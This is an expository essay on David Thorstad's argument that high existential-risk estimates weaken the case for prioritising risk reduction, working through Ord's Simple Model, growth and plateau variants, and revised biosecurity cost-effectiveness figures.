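# Whether arguing that existential risks are high undermines the case for prioritising their reduction

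## The usual argument from high risk and the challenge to it

An existential risk, a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss could happen even if people survive, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Existential risks include natural ones, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and human-made ones, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence with goals hostile to human ones. Most mathematical work on the subject treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction.

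Some philosophers and philanthropists argue that reducing existential risk should be one of the world's top priorities, often on the grounds that the risk is high. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has replied that this argument weakens their case. If every century is as dangerous as they think this one is, humanity will probably not last long, so getting it safely through this century gains less than it would in a safer world. Whether Thorstad is right depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what later centuries will be like.

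### Why extinction might matter so much

Many of these arguments start from a comparison by Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's people with a war that kills everyone. As *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) retells it, nations fall in the first war and recovery takes centuries, but some people survive to rebuild. Parfit held that the second war, which leaves no one to recover, would be many times worse, although its death toll is only about one percent higher.

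The extra deaths cannot account for such a large difference. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people are going to die, many of them horribly and early, even if humanity never goes extinct. The fact that others will survive them seems to be what matters. Some philosophers explain this by the number of good lives a long future could hold, and others by the projects, cultures and traditions that extinction would leave unfinished.

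Getting from Parfit's comparison to a priority requires a way of weighing chances. The usual one is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one in a thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives. Tom Adamczewski's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2017) cites Bostrom's claim that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, could contain 10^23 humans. If an action raised the probability of such a future by one in a billion, its expected value would be a hundred trillion lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive.

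Calculations like these underlie what Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomically high expected value. In a comment under *High Risk, Low Reward*, a guest post for an Oxford ethics blog, Thorstad explained that he specified the best ways because it would be uncharitable to judge the view by anything but its most promising projects. The thesis is much stronger than the claim that reducing existential risk is worthwhile. Someone could reject it and still agree with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction. Riley Harris, in a *Summary* for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, writes that Thorstad himself thinks this work may be valuable as one of several competing global priorities.

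Longtermism is the broader view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have defended a strong version, which holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. When longtermists propose something concrete to do, it is usually to reduce existential risk, so much of the practical case for longtermism depends on the astronomical value thesis.

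### The estimates

Three estimates recur in the literature, and Thorstad takes all of them as background to the dispute. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100 in a 2003 book. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

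These figures measure different things. Rees's is for a collapse of civilisation, after which survivors might rebuild, so it is not strictly an estimate of existential risk. The conference figure covers only extinction, while Ord's also includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. All are judgements, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency.

Ord has at least shown how he reached his judgement. On the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#72*; Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he gave a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity would remain in charge of its future through that transition. Half of the remaining 20% gives a 10% risk from AI, which is more than half of his total. Engineered pandemics come next at one in 30, and all natural risks together come to about one in 10,000.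 Ord does not seem to have changed his estimate much since. In a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still puts the total risk this century at roughly one in six.

Thorstad rounds such figures to 20% for illustration, and uses "existential risk pessimism" to mean the view that existential risk this century is very high. The argument doesn't depend on the 20% being correct, because the question is what would follow if it were.

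### From high risk to high priority

Pessimism about existential risk seems to support the astronomical value thesis. People ordinarily take more trouble over dangers that are more probable, and a government that learned a dam was ten times more likely to burst than it had believed would not cut the repair budget. On this view, defenders of the thesis should try to show that existential risk is high, and their opponents should try to show that it is lower.

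A simple calculation supports this argument. Let A be the value of humanity reaching its full potential and R the total risk that it never does, so that the future has an expected value of (1 − R)A. If R is 20%, reducing it by a tenth of its value, to 18%, gains 0.02A, whereas the same proportional reduction gains only 0.002A if R is 2%. The reduction is worth ten times as much when the risk is ten times as high, and if A is immense, the gain is immense too.

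Adamczewski, following Ord, calls this the trivial model and thinks it unhelpful. The model treats A as all or nothing, so a thousand good centuries followed by extinction would have no value, though they are clearly better than none. A worse problem is that R is the risk of failure over the whole future, but it is easy to use the risk for this century by mistake. Doing so assumes that A is secured once the century ends, and ignores every later risk.

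Not every advocate relies on a high estimate of the risk. A LessWrong discussion, *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which Ord considers a reader who puts the risk from AI at one in 100 instead of one in ten. Ord answers that a risk of either size "would be a key global priority". Another forum post, *The value of x-risk reduction*, reports a similar claim from the podcast, that if the risk is low there is a longer future to protect, and if it is high people have probably neglected it, so extra effort goes further. Thorstad's objection does less to weaken these arguments than it does to weaken a case that rests entirely on the danger being enormous.

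### Who saw the difficulty first

Ord, himself an advocate of reducing existential risk, appears to have been the first to set out this difficulty in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), an unpublished report written six years before *The Precipice*. He described a simple and natural model on which the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and asked what one would have to add to the model to make that value vast.

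Adamczewski expanded Ord's note into a fuller model and put it online in December 2017, according to the paper's bibliographic record. (A January 2018 version of the manuscript is under the name Thomas M. Sittler.) The paper quotes Ord's explanation of why the value stays moderate. If the risk per century is high, there is not much future to come, and if it is low, nobody can make a large absolute difference to the chance of getting that future. Ord added that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes". Adamczewski also concluded that getting safely to a given date is worth more the lower the risk is after it, a general point that recurs throughout later work.

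*The Precipice* brought the point to a wider readership, though not prominently. On page 275, Ord notes that the effect is counterintuitive, since people who think the risk is low typically cite this as a reason not to prioritise it. Ord did not conclude that the case for prioritisation fails, and the podcast with Wiblin and colleagues suggests why. Ord said there that humanity cannot survive many centuries with a one-in-six risk in each, so the present dangerous period can last only a handful of centuries before people either lower the risk or succumb to it.

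Thorstad turned what had been a caveat into an objection. In a March 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad extended the model of Ord and Adamczewski and argued that pessimism at best has no effect on the value of reducing risk and at worst lowers it considerably. Thorstad posted a version on the Effective Altruism Forum that August, and *Philosophy and Public Affairs* published the developed argument in 2023 as *High risk, low reward*. In "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", published in *Ethics* in 2024, Thorstad called the reversal the dialectical flip, in which arguments for high risk help the opponents of prioritisation and arguments for low risk help its defenders.

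In responding to the last of these, Ord broadly agreed about the flip but remarked that he had already made much the same point in *The Precipice*. He was a little surprised that Thorstad had cited the book as an example of belief in a temporary danger and not for this point. His remark seems fair. Thorstad added a systematic search for ways a pessimist might rescue the astronomical value thesis, and concluded that the best of them, positing a danger that soon passes for good, lacks adequate support.

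The objection is unusual in how much it grants. Many critics of longtermism dispute its ethics. A reviewer of Ord's book in The New York Review of Books, for instance, complained that giving humanity's potential future its full weight threatens to make us "moral slaves to that future". Thorstad does not dispute that weight, the use of expected value, or the assumption that more good lives make a better world, but tries to show that the pessimist's own high estimate of the risk weakens the case for prioritising its reduction. Other critics do not appeal to the level of risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against making the reduction of existential risk the sole priority because people can influence the long-term future in many other ways.

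Later researchers have mostly kept the model and tried to make it more realistic. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* credits it to Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski and adds more complicated patterns of risk. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be* credits Ord alone with introducing it, and criticises the earlier framework for being unable to handle units of time shorter than a century. This limitation is a problem for people worried about AI.

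### Three claims that are easy to run together

Thorstad's challenge is often summed up in a sentence, and the sentence tends to contain more than one claim. It helps to set them out:

1. High existential risk lowers the value of reducing existential risk.
2. Arguments that the risk is high therefore support the opponents of prioritisation.
3. Advocates of prioritisation should therefore stop making those arguments.

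Each of these claims needs its own defence. Whether high risk lowers the expected value of reducing it depends on the model. In the simplest model, the level of risk makes no difference. Much depends on which centuries are dangerous and on whether anyone can make more than one of them safer. Even if high risk does lower the value of reducing it, that value could fall by nine tenths and still exceed the value of anything else one could do with the money.

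Whether an argument for high risk supports the other side depends on what that particular argument establishes. Evidence that a certain technology could kill everyone in the next thirty years may or may not be a reason to expect danger in the year 3000, and the objection needs that later danger. Thorstad adds a similar condition, writing that the parties may have been arguing for their opponents "unless more is said". An advocate who argues that the danger is high now and will soon pass has said more, and the dispute is then about whether it will soon pass.

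The advice to stop arguing that risks are high goes a step further. Its bluntest statement is in a Vanderbilt University news item, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), which says Thorstad's work implies that advocates "would do well to stop trying to convince people that risks are already high". *High risk, low reward* makes the more careful claim that pessimism is "a hindrance rather than a support" to the case for reducing risk, which leaves open what anyone ought to say in public. Justifying the advice would require knowing how real audiences respond to high estimates, and few people work out the expected length of the future before deciding whether to care. It would also require explaining why someone who sincerely believes the risk is one in six should keep quiet because the number is inconvenient. The advice could even be sound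 if the mathematics were wrong, provided that frightening people made them give up.

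## Why constant high risk lowers the value of surviving one century

The claim that high existential risk lowers the value of reducing it rests on a short algebraic model from Ord, which Thorstad calls the Simple Model. The model uses two quantities, the value v of a century of human existence and the risk r that humanity goes extinct during a century.

### The Simple Model

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r, and that all existential catastrophes are extinctions, so nothing of value follows one. Thorstad admits that these assumptions are restrictive and spends much of the paper relaxing them.

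A century adds to the total only if humanity gets through it. The chance of getting through this one is 1 − r, so this century contributes (1 − r)v to the expected value of the world. To get through the next century as well, people have to survive twice, which has probability (1 − r)², and the century after that contributes (1 − r)³v. If V is the expected value of the world, future included, then

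V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + ...]

The series in the brackets never ends, but it has a finite sum. Call the sum S. Multiplying S by 1 − r turns each term into the next one, which gives the same series without its first term. So S − (1 − r)S = 1 − r, which means that rS = 1 − r, and

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a constant risk of 20% per century, the whole human future, including this century, is worth 4v, or four times as much as one century. At a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

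The same fraction, without the v, is the number of centuries humanity can expect to last. Adamczewski, writing as Sittler, gives the examples of one century at a risk of 50% and 99 centuries at 1%. Even at 1%, half of the expected duration falls within the first 69 centuries, and at 20%, half falls within just over three. Unless the risk is extremely low, the billions of years that advocates often mention contribute almost nothing to the expected duration in a model of this kind.

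Now suppose that people do something about the risk. They cut this century's risk by a fraction f of itself, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave every later century as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. Survival is worth this century plus everything that comes after it, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. Multiplying the extra chance by what it is a chance of gives

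fr × v/r = fv

Raising the estimate of a constant risk from 2% to 20% per century doesn't change the value of halving this century's risk, because the larger reduction in risk is offset by the lower value of the future. If v is the value of one century, halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth 50v, which is also a gain of 0.5v.

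The fraction of risk removed, f, is at most 1, so the gain is at most v, the value of one century. On these assumptions, that limit applies to any action confined to this century, even though the future as a whole might be worth 999v.

### Why a safe century buys only a century

Ord has compared the risk this century to Russian roulette, which helps to explain the ceiling. Someone who has to play once a year, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, survives five more years on average. If a friend takes the bullet out for one year, the player is certain to survive that year but then faces the same average of five more years, so the friend has added only one year to the player's life expectancy.

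Someone who played Russian roulette once a year with a hundred-chamber revolver would live 99 more years on average. Unloading the gun for one turn would still add only one year to that average, because the gun probably wouldn't have fired on that turn anyway.

Removing the danger of extinction for one century is worth one century on average, whether the risk is high or low, because the same danger returns in the next. At 20% risk, preventing an extinction that would otherwise have happened this century gains five centuries on average, this one and four more. But there was only a one in five chance that it would have happened, so the average gain from removing the danger is a fifth of five centuries, or one century. At 1% risk, there is a one in a hundred chance of gaining a hundred centuries, which also averages one century.

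According to Sittler, Ord did not find this answer disappointing. Halving the risk this century adds half a century of civilisation in expectation. That is a large benefit, but achieving it might require people to give up new technologies or accept much stronger security and surveillance. The benefit is roughly proportionate to the difficulty of achieving it.

### Percentage points

One could object that the Simple Model's result rests on an unfair comparison. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is probably harder than halving it from 2% to 1%. Perhaps the comparison should use absolute reductions, from r to r − f, which remove the same number of percentage points, instead of relative reductions, from r to (1 − f)r.

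Measuring the reduction in absolute terms makes things worse for the pessimist. Cutting this century's risk by f adds f to the chance of a future worth v/r, so the cut is worth fv/r, which falls as r rises. For example, removing one percentage point of risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% but 0.05v when it is 20%. The value still can't exceed v, because f can't be larger than r.

Sittler follows Ord in preferring the relative version. Each percentage point of risk is probably harder to remove when only a few remain, and a fixed fraction captures this better than a fixed amount.

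The claim that pessimism is irrelevant holds only if the same effort removes the same fraction of the risk whether the risk is high or low, and the algebra doesn't establish this. Suppose that a billion dollars would remove 1% of a small risk that governments already manage well, but 5% of a large one that they have ignored. The large risk would then be five times as good a target, even in the Simple Model. An argument that this risk is large and neglected would therefore strengthen the case for prioritising it, though mostly because of the neglect.

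### Reductions that last

The argument so far assumes that the benefit lasts for only one century. Some measures may have longer-lasting benefits, and Sittler quotes Ord's examples: nuclear arms control methods that people can reuse against later threats, foundational research on existential risk, and stable institutions for dealing with new risks.

Extending the protection by a few centuries does not add much value. If people removed all risk for the next N centuries, they would gain N centuries' worth of value and then face the same risk as before. Removing all risk for a thousand years would therefore be worth 10v, where v is the value of one century.

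A permanent reduction is more interesting. Suppose that one action today cuts the risk by the fraction f in this and every later century. The expected value of the world was v/r − v, and is now v/[(1 − f)r] − v. The difference is

[f/(1 − f)] × (v/r)

Unlike in the earlier results, the value here grows without limit as f approaches 1, and abolishing existential risk for ever would be infinitely valuable. Thorstad knows of no proposal that would do so. For smaller reductions, the values in *High risk, low reward* are surprisingly small. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century to come is worth five ninths of v, because the risk is still 18% and humanity does not last much longer. Cutting it by nine tenths for ever is worth 45v. At 0.2% risk, the same two cuts would be worth about 56v and 4,500v, so pessimism about the level of risk again weakens the case for reducing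 it.

Harris points out an exception. Permanently reducing the risk to a given level is worth about the same wherever it started. Reducing it to 0.1% for ever is worth 995v starting from 20%, and 950v starting from 2%. But the pessimist, who starts at 20%, has to remove 99.5% of the risk to reach that level, while someone who starts at 2% has to remove 95%.

Muñoz Morán calculates how the value of cutting existential risk by one part in ten thousand depends on how long the effect lasts, measuring that value in years of the world as it is now. If each year has the same value and the annual risk is constant, at a level equivalent to about 20% a century, an effect lasting one year is worth slightly less than an hour. An effect lasting 50 years is worth less than two days, and one lasting 2,000 years is worth about 16 days. A permanent reduction is worth scarcely more, because at this level of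 risk there is unlikely to be anyone left to benefit after 2,000 years. Muñoz Morán suspects that real effects seldom last longer than 50 years, since politics and technology change and somebody else would often have taken the same step later. Muñoz Morán makes clear that this is a guess, but it is difficult to think of many institutions that have reduced a danger steadily for centuries.

### Growth in value

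The assumption that every century is worth the same is the least believable of the three. If people survive, there may be more of them, living longer and better lives. Such growth increases the value of reducing risk. Reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 82%. Every later century becomes more likely in the same proportion, so the reduction gains one fortieth of the value of the entire future, which is a larger amount if later centuries are worth more.

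Thorstad first lets value grow linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first. A relative reduction f in this century's risk is then worth fv/r. With quadratic growth, where the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first, the reduction is worth fv(2 − r)/r². An appendix to *High risk, low reward* adds cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions at a steady speed. These are the values of a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk, with the Simple Model for comparison:

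| Growth in value | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% | Risk 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Simple Model) | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

In the 20% column, growth raises the value of the reduction for the pessimist, but only to 60 centuries' worth even with cubic growth. The optimist gains far more from the same growth. The reduction is worth 100 times as much at a 0.2% risk as at a 20% risk with linear growth, about 11,000 times as much with quadratic growth and more than a million times as much with cubic growth.

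Growth has this effect because it puts most of the value into later centuries, which high risk makes us less likely to reach. With quadratic growth and a 20% risk per century, the century that contributes most to the total is the ninth. After that, the falling chance of survival outweighs the rising value. At 0.2% risk, the peak comes at about the thousandth century, when each century is worth a million times as much as the first.

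Faster growth of the same general kind can strengthen the pessimist's case only up to a point. Muñoz Morán proves that the expected value of the future stays finite under any of these growth patterns as long as the risk does not fall to zero. The abridged version by Rethink Priorities explains that constant risk removes the same proportion of the remaining chance of survival in every period, while linear, quadratic or cubic growth adds a smaller and smaller proportion to value. Quadratic growth adds 21% between the tenth century and the eleventh, but only 2% between the hundredth and the next, while a constant 20% risk still removes 20% of the remaining chance of survival each century.

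Exponential growth is different because value rises by the same proportion each century. If value grows by 25% or more each century, it cancels a 20% risk and the expected value of the future is infinite. Growth of 25% a century is less than 0.25% a year, much slower than economies have grown recently. Thorstad answers that such growth cannot last. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year from $12,000, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries. Income is also a poor guide to value, since a person a million times richer than another is not a million times better off.

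However, even temporary exponential growth can make a difference. Sittler considers a risk of 10% per century and a population that grows by 11% per century, just enough to offset it. After 15 centuries, the population would be about five times today's, which Earth might be able to support. Over those 15 centuries, halving this century's risk gains about 0.8 of a century at today's population. (The paper prints a figure ten times larger, but its worked example omits a factor of r that appears in its general formula.) The corrected gain is larger than the half century that halving gains in the Simple Model, but still far from astronomical.

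### Fast growth followed by a plateau

Thorstad's growth models assume that the value of each century grows slowly at first, which someone who expects a vast future could reasonably reject. On the quadratic model, the next century is worth four times as much as this one, and the tenth is worth a hundred times as much. A civilisation that learned to capture much of the sun's energy, or to settle many other worlds, might expand very quickly and then run out of room. Each of its later centuries could be worth millions or billions of times as much as the present one, and their value would stay at about that level for as long as the civilisation survived.

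*High risk, low reward* contains no model of this kind. Muñoz Morán does include one, called logistic growth, in which value rises at an increasing rate and then levels off at a cap. With constant value, the action that cuts the risk by one part in ten thousand for a single year was worth 0.0001 years of the present world. With logistic growth, it is worth 36 years, about 360,000 times as much, at the same constant risk of about 20% a century.

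The size of that number depends on how high the cap is and how soon value reaches it, and Muñoz Morán warns that there is very little data for choosing either. It is more useful to see how the answer changes. Suppose that this century and the following ones are worth v each until a plateau begins, after n centuries, and that every century from then on is worth Kv. The Simple Model extends easily to this case. A relative reduction f in this century's risk is worth

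fv[1 + (K − 1)(1 − r)ⁿ]

The factor (1 − r)ⁿ is the chance of surviving until the plateau. If K is one million, a 10% reduction has these values:

| Plateau begins after | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64,000v | 96,000v | 99,600v |
| 10 centuries | 10,700v | 81,700v | 98,000v |
| 50 centuries | 1.5v | 36,400v | 90,500v |

Thorstad concludes that optimistic assumptions about growth are not enough to reconcile pessimism with the astronomical value thesis, but the top row is a counterexample. If humanity is two centuries away from a plateau a million times more valuable than the present, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 64,000 centuries like this one, even if every century carries a 20% risk of extinction. Pessimism reduces the value by only about a third. Someone who expected such growth could be this pessimistic about the risk and still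 treat reducing it as an overwhelming priority.

The numbers still fall from right to left, however, so even here arguing that the risk is higher does not strengthen the case for reducing it. The numbers in the 20% column also fall very quickly with delay. Thorstad makes the same point about expansion into space, which "had better begin soon" if it is to help. This rules out counting on the 10^23 people of the Virgo Supercluster, which is more than a hundred million light years across and would take at least tens of millions of years to fill. At a constant risk of 20% a century, the chance of lasting even 100,000 years is about one in 10^97. A pessimist who assumes this risk can count only on what people could reach in the next few thousand years, which means the solar system and some nearby stars.

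It is hard to say whether a millionfold increase could happen that soon. Better lives alone could hardly produce it, so it would require vastly more people or minds of some other kind. Thorstad notes that the best demographic models project a shrinking population, and that most economists think more resources no longer reliably produce more people. These are reasonable grounds for doubt about the next century or two, but weaker evidence about what a much more advanced civilisation would do. With K in the millions, even a small chance of an early plateau has a large effect on the expected value.

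### Constant risk and certain extinction

Critics object most to the assumption that the risk stays constant. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Humanity therefore eventually dies out with probability one, however small r is, as long as it is above zero.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead, whose doctoral thesis helped start the debate about the far future, has argued against this kind of confidence. According to Sittler, Beckstead thinks nobody knows enough to put the chance of humanity surviving for a billion years below 1% or above 99%. Sittler disagrees, because surviving a billion years means surviving ten million centuries in a row. Even with a risk of only one in a million per century, the chance of doing so is about one in 22,000, so a very low estimate seems less overconfident.

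Sittler also uses Bostrom's image of an urn to describe a world in which constant risk would make sense. Each invention is a ball drawn from the urn. Most balls are white or grey, for beneficial or mixed inventions, but a black ball is an invention that destroys the civilisation that draws it. If the urn is bottomless, having survived every draw so far does not make the next one safe. But if a few causes account for most of the danger, surviving for a long time would suggest that people had dealt with them, and the risk should fall.

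The argument depends little on extinction being certain. A constant risk of one in a million per century also makes extinction certain eventually, but it leaves humanity an expected future of about a million centuries. It is hard to accept that risk is both high and constant. At 20% a century, the chance of surviving another 5,000 years is about one in 70,000. The estimates that pessimists cite extend only to around 2100, so they cannot support such a conclusion.

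A pessimist therefore has good reason to reject the assumption that risk stays constant, either because the danger will fall or because nobody knows whether it will. But risk could also rise, since future technology will probably be more powerful than today's. Thorstad observes that the usual reason for thinking the risk is high now could equally be a reason to expect it to rise. The advocate needs a different assumption about risk in later centuries, and a high estimate for this century doesn't provide one.

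### Large without being astronomical

Strictly speaking, pessimism about existential risk makes no difference in only one of these cases, a relative reduction in this century's risk when every century has the same value. It lowers the value of an absolute reduction, of a proportional reduction in every century, and of any reduction when later centuries are worth more than this one. Reducing existential risk may still be a good use of money, since a benefit can be very large without being astronomical.

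Muñoz Morán values a year of the present world at about 8 billion people times 0.85 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health), which makes a century worth 680 billion healthy years. In the Simple Model at 20% risk, a one in a billion increase in the chance of surviving this century is then worth about 3,400 healthy years, or some fifty lifetimes, compared with the hundred trillion lives in the Virgo Supercluster calculation. That is an excellent result for a small project but a poor one for a large government programme. For even smaller reductions in risk, ordinary charity can easily do more good. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers an action worth one trillionth of a century, which by these rough figures is about eight months of one person's healthy life. Lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

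Rethink Priorities concludes that reducing existential risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which rests on many assumptions, but the case for larger reductions may not need vast value. Even in the Simple Model, which assumes no growth, no lasting benefit and no safer future, cutting this century's risk by one part in ten thousand would be worth 68 million healthy years. If that reduction cost a billion dollars, each healthy year would cost about $15, while health services in rich countries routinely pay thousands.

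## Raising the estimate of one risk and raising the estimate of all the others

The Simple Model treats all existential risk as a single quantity, but few advocates argue about it that way. One group campaigns for pandemic defences and another for safer AI, and each tries to show that the risk it works on is greater than people think. A group that succeeds raises the estimate of that risk and leaves the other estimates unchanged.

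Background risk is all the existential risk that a given action does not affect, such as the risk from AI for a vaccine programme or the risk from pandemics for an AI safety project.

### A price for biosecurity

The most-cited estimate of this kind comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), which considers a $250 billion programme to bring health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards and maintain them for a century. The World Bank expected such measures to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a relative reduction of only 1% in the risk of extinction from disease, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a disease to defeat medical defences.

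They calculated the cost per life-year as C/(N × L × R), where C is the cost of reducing the risk, N is the expected number of extinction-level biological catastrophes per century, L is the number of life-years each would destroy, and R is the fraction of the risk removed. For L they used 10^16, which is a population of 10 billion lasting a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species survives.

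N is the hardest to estimate, so the paper uses three models. Model 1 uses the 2008 Oxford conference survey, in which the median estimate for extinction by an engineered pandemic before 2100 was 2%. Model 2 starts from the chance of a laboratory accident and assumes that one resulting pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. Model 3 extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. Saving a life-year costs between 12.5 cents and $5 under Model 1, and at most $1,600 under the other two. Rich countries often consider anything below $100,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life.

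### Period risk and cumulative risk

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that such calculations mix up two kinds of risk. Period risk is the chance of a catastrophe within one period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the period risk is r in every century, the cumulative risk over k centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^k. A period risk of 20% per century gives a cumulative risk of 67% over five centuries and 89% over ten.

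Thorstad's main example is Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, even if only a billion people live on Earth for the next billion years. The claim holds if it refers to cumulative risk, because saving everyone who would have lived in those billion years requires raising the chance of surviving all of them. But for that chance to be even one in a hundred million, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million, a hundred thousand times lower than the pessimist's 20%. Ord replies that the action itself need not make the risk that low, as long as there is some chance that it will become that low anyway.

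The biosecurity estimate has the same problem, because humanity gets the full 10^16 life-years only if it survives all 10,000 centuries of the million years. Thorstad kept the price, the 1% cut and the population, but added a constant total risk r in every century. This risk is the biological risk b plus the risk n from everything else, on the simplifying assumption that the two kinds of catastrophe never happen in the same century.

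Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century, so the future holds 10^12 × (1 − r)/r life-years in expectation. If the programme lowers b by 1% in every century, r becomes r − 0.01b, and the gain is

10^12 × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)]

If it lowers b in this century only, the chance of surviving the century goes up by 0.01b. Surviving it is worth 10^12/r life-years, counting this century and all later ones, so the gain is

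10^12 × 0.01b / r

Dividing $250 billion by these gains gives Thorstad's revised costs per life-year at a total risk of 20%:

| | Original estimate | Cut in every century | Cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| Model 2 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Model 3 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

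The upper figures for Model 1 should be ten times higher. Thorstad gives the lowest biological risk in that model as 0.005 per century, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure is 0.0005. With their figure, the ranges become $50 to $2,000 and $250 to $10,000.

Thorstad compares these costs with a rough benchmark of $100 per life-year, based on the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that the best global health charities save a life for several thousand dollars. Only the lowest costs under Model 1 beat that benchmark, and only if the cut in risk is permanent. By the more generous standard of government health spending, the programme still looks good on Model 1 but doubtful on Model 2.

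The last column is the fairer comparison, because the $250 billion pays for one century of protection. Thorstad describes the original calculation as covering a cut in risk in every century, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted only the catastrophes expected in one. The one-century formula changes only the value of survival in their calculation, from 10^16 life-years to 5 × 10^12, so the cost per life-year rises 2,000-fold.

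### Whose estimate goes up

Thorstad concludes that a higher background risk makes it less valuable to reduce any particular risk. The formulas also show what happens when b rises and n does not, which the paper does not work out. The one-century gain can be rewritten as

10^10 × b/(b + n)

The fraction b/(b + n) is biology's share of the total risk, so it rises with b and falls with n. Persuading people that engineered pandemics are more dangerous than they thought therefore strengthens the case for biosecurity, even if the danger is the same in every century, while persuading them that AI is more dangerous weakens it.

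The following costs per life-year apply Thorstad's formulas to some new combinations of risks:

| Biological risk per century | Other risk per century | Cut in this century only | Cut in every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | $250 | $50 |
| 6% | 18% | $100 | $24 |
| 18% | 18% | $50 | $18 |
| 54% | 18% | $33 | $24 |
| 2% | 8% | $125 | $12 |
| 2% | 38% | $500 | $200 |

In the first four rows, only the biological risk changes. Tripling it from 2% to 6% makes a one-century cut two and a half times as cost-effective, even though the total risk rises. Further increases improve cost-effectiveness less and less, and the cost can never fall below $25, the cost if biological risk were the only risk. In that case, a higher estimate would make no difference, as in the Simple Model.

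The gain from a lasting cut, by contrast, is greatest when b is almost exactly equal to n, and declines as b rises further. A higher biological risk makes a 1% cut larger, but it also shortens the future in which the cut can help. Once biology accounts for more than half of the total risk, the second effect outweighs the first. Most campaigns target risks that make up well under half of the total, but on Ord's figures AI accounts for more than half, with 10% out of a total of one in six. If AI risk were 20% instead and the other risks were unchanged, a lasting 1% cut in it would be worth about a fifth less.

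For a one-century cut in risk, biosecurity beats the benchmark of $100 per life-year only if biology makes up at least a quarter of all existential risk, whether the total is 2% or 40%. Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics is a fifth of his total, which gives a cost of $125 per life-year. The conference survey's estimate of 2% out of 19% gives about $240. An advocate seeking to change this result would do better to argue about biology's share than about total risk.

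Ord uses the same fraction to allocate funding. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes his principle that the world should fund each risk in proportion to its contribution to the total, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which are more tractable. It objects that Ord makes hardly any effort to find out how tractable they are. The objection also applies to the table above, where every row assumes that $250 billion removes 1% of biological risk. If a large biological risk came from many determined attackers, the money might remove much less.

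### Other dangers now and other dangers later

The table assumes that each estimate holds for every century, but the estimates that advocates publicise are mostly for the period up to 2100. If people revise only their estimates for this century, the one-century gain is 0.01 times this century's biological risk, multiplied by 10^12 divided by the total risk per century afterwards. Doubling this century's biological risk then doubles the gain, and a shorter future doesn't limit the increase. Doubling this century's other risks has no effect on the gain in Thorstad's model, which excludes two catastrophes in the same century.

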